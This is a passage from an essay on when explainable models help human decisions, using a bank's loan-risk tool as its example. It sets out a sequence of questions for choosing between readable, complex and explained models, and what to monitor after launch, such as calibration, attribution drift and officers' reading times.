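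Another reply is that users need to know what a prediction already accounts for before they can combine it with their own information. Suppose an applicant mentions that she has just lost her job. An officer who sees only "23% risk" can't tell whether the model has already included this, and may count the bad news twice or not at all. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* similarly argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output so that they can evaluate it. Part of this need is easy to meet, because a list of the model's inputs, even without their weights, would show the officer whether the job loss had been counted.

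A less accurate model could lead to better care if doctors understood it well enough to correct more of its mistakes, as the officers do with the readable model in the invented comparison. The experiments so far give little reason to assume that doctors will do so. Validation therefore has to come first, and it has to include the people who will use the tool. An explanation cannot make up for a model that nobody has tested on the right cases. A refused applicant, however, cannot learn from accuracy tests which record to dispute.

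### A sequence of questions

The bank can settle most of the choice by answering these questions in order:

1. Do predictions improve decisions by enough to pay for a model? The bank compares officers with and without predictions on recent cases with known outcomes. If officers alone were right 80% of the time, they would make 2,000 errors, and the prediction-only tool in the example would save $50,000 a year before the cost of building and running it. If the saving is smaller than that cost, or there are too few cases for a proper test, the bank should use no tool.
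2. Does a readable model lead to final decisions that are about as good? If so, the bank should use it. A small difference in cost is not worth the trouble of maintaining explanations.
3. If the complex model is clearly better, does the bank owe anyone reasons, and can its developers produce explanations that are true of the model? If it owes reasons and they can't, it has to return to the readable model, or to no tool if the readable one does not help.
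4. Do officers decide better with the explanations, by enough to cover the extra cost? If so, the bank should use the explained tool. If not, officers should get the prediction only, preferably as a well-calibrated probability with a list of the inputs. The developers can still use explanations to look for faults, and applicants can still receive their reasons.

The best choice of tool depends on the task. For a benefits office, a short checklist may work as well as anything else. A hospital that reads X-rays may need a complex model, but it can omit saliency maps if they don't improve its doctors' diagnoses. Explanation is more likely to be worthwhile in a caseworker's tool that quotes its evidence.

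### What to monitor after launch

The answers can change after launch, so the bank has to keep measuring accuracy and calibration as borrowers repay or default. It can also approve a small random sample of applicants just over its risk limit. Some of them will default, but the bank will learn whether it has been refusing the right people.

Until those outcomes arrive, developers can watch for shifts in the pattern of feature attributions, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes. For example, if a short time in the job starts adding far more to the average prediction, many applicants may have recently changed jobs. The paper used SHAP because LIME took much longer on boosted trees. However, this method can miss the effect of a recession that makes the same kinds of people default more often, because the inputs and the model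 may stay the same, in which case the attributions will too.

The bank should also record how often officers follow right advice and how often they correct wrong advice. In the invented comparison, the explanation only leads officers to follow more advice, right or wrong, so it stops paying for itself if the tool's accuracy falls from 85% to about 81%. If an explanation instead left officers following 90% of right advice but raised the share of wrong advice they corrected to 53%, it would save the same amount at first and become more valuable as the tool got worse. A bank that tracked only total errors at launch could not tell these two explanations apart.

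Reading times are also worth recording, because a fall from 20 seconds to two probably means officers have stopped reading the explanations. The developers also need to check the errors for different groups of applicants after each retraining.

Someone also has to act on the results. The clinicians in Mingels's interviews reported limited legal and organisational support for responding to errors. Before launch, the bank should name a person officers can report suspicious advice to, give that person the authority to switch the tool off, and set the level of accuracy below which that person must do so.
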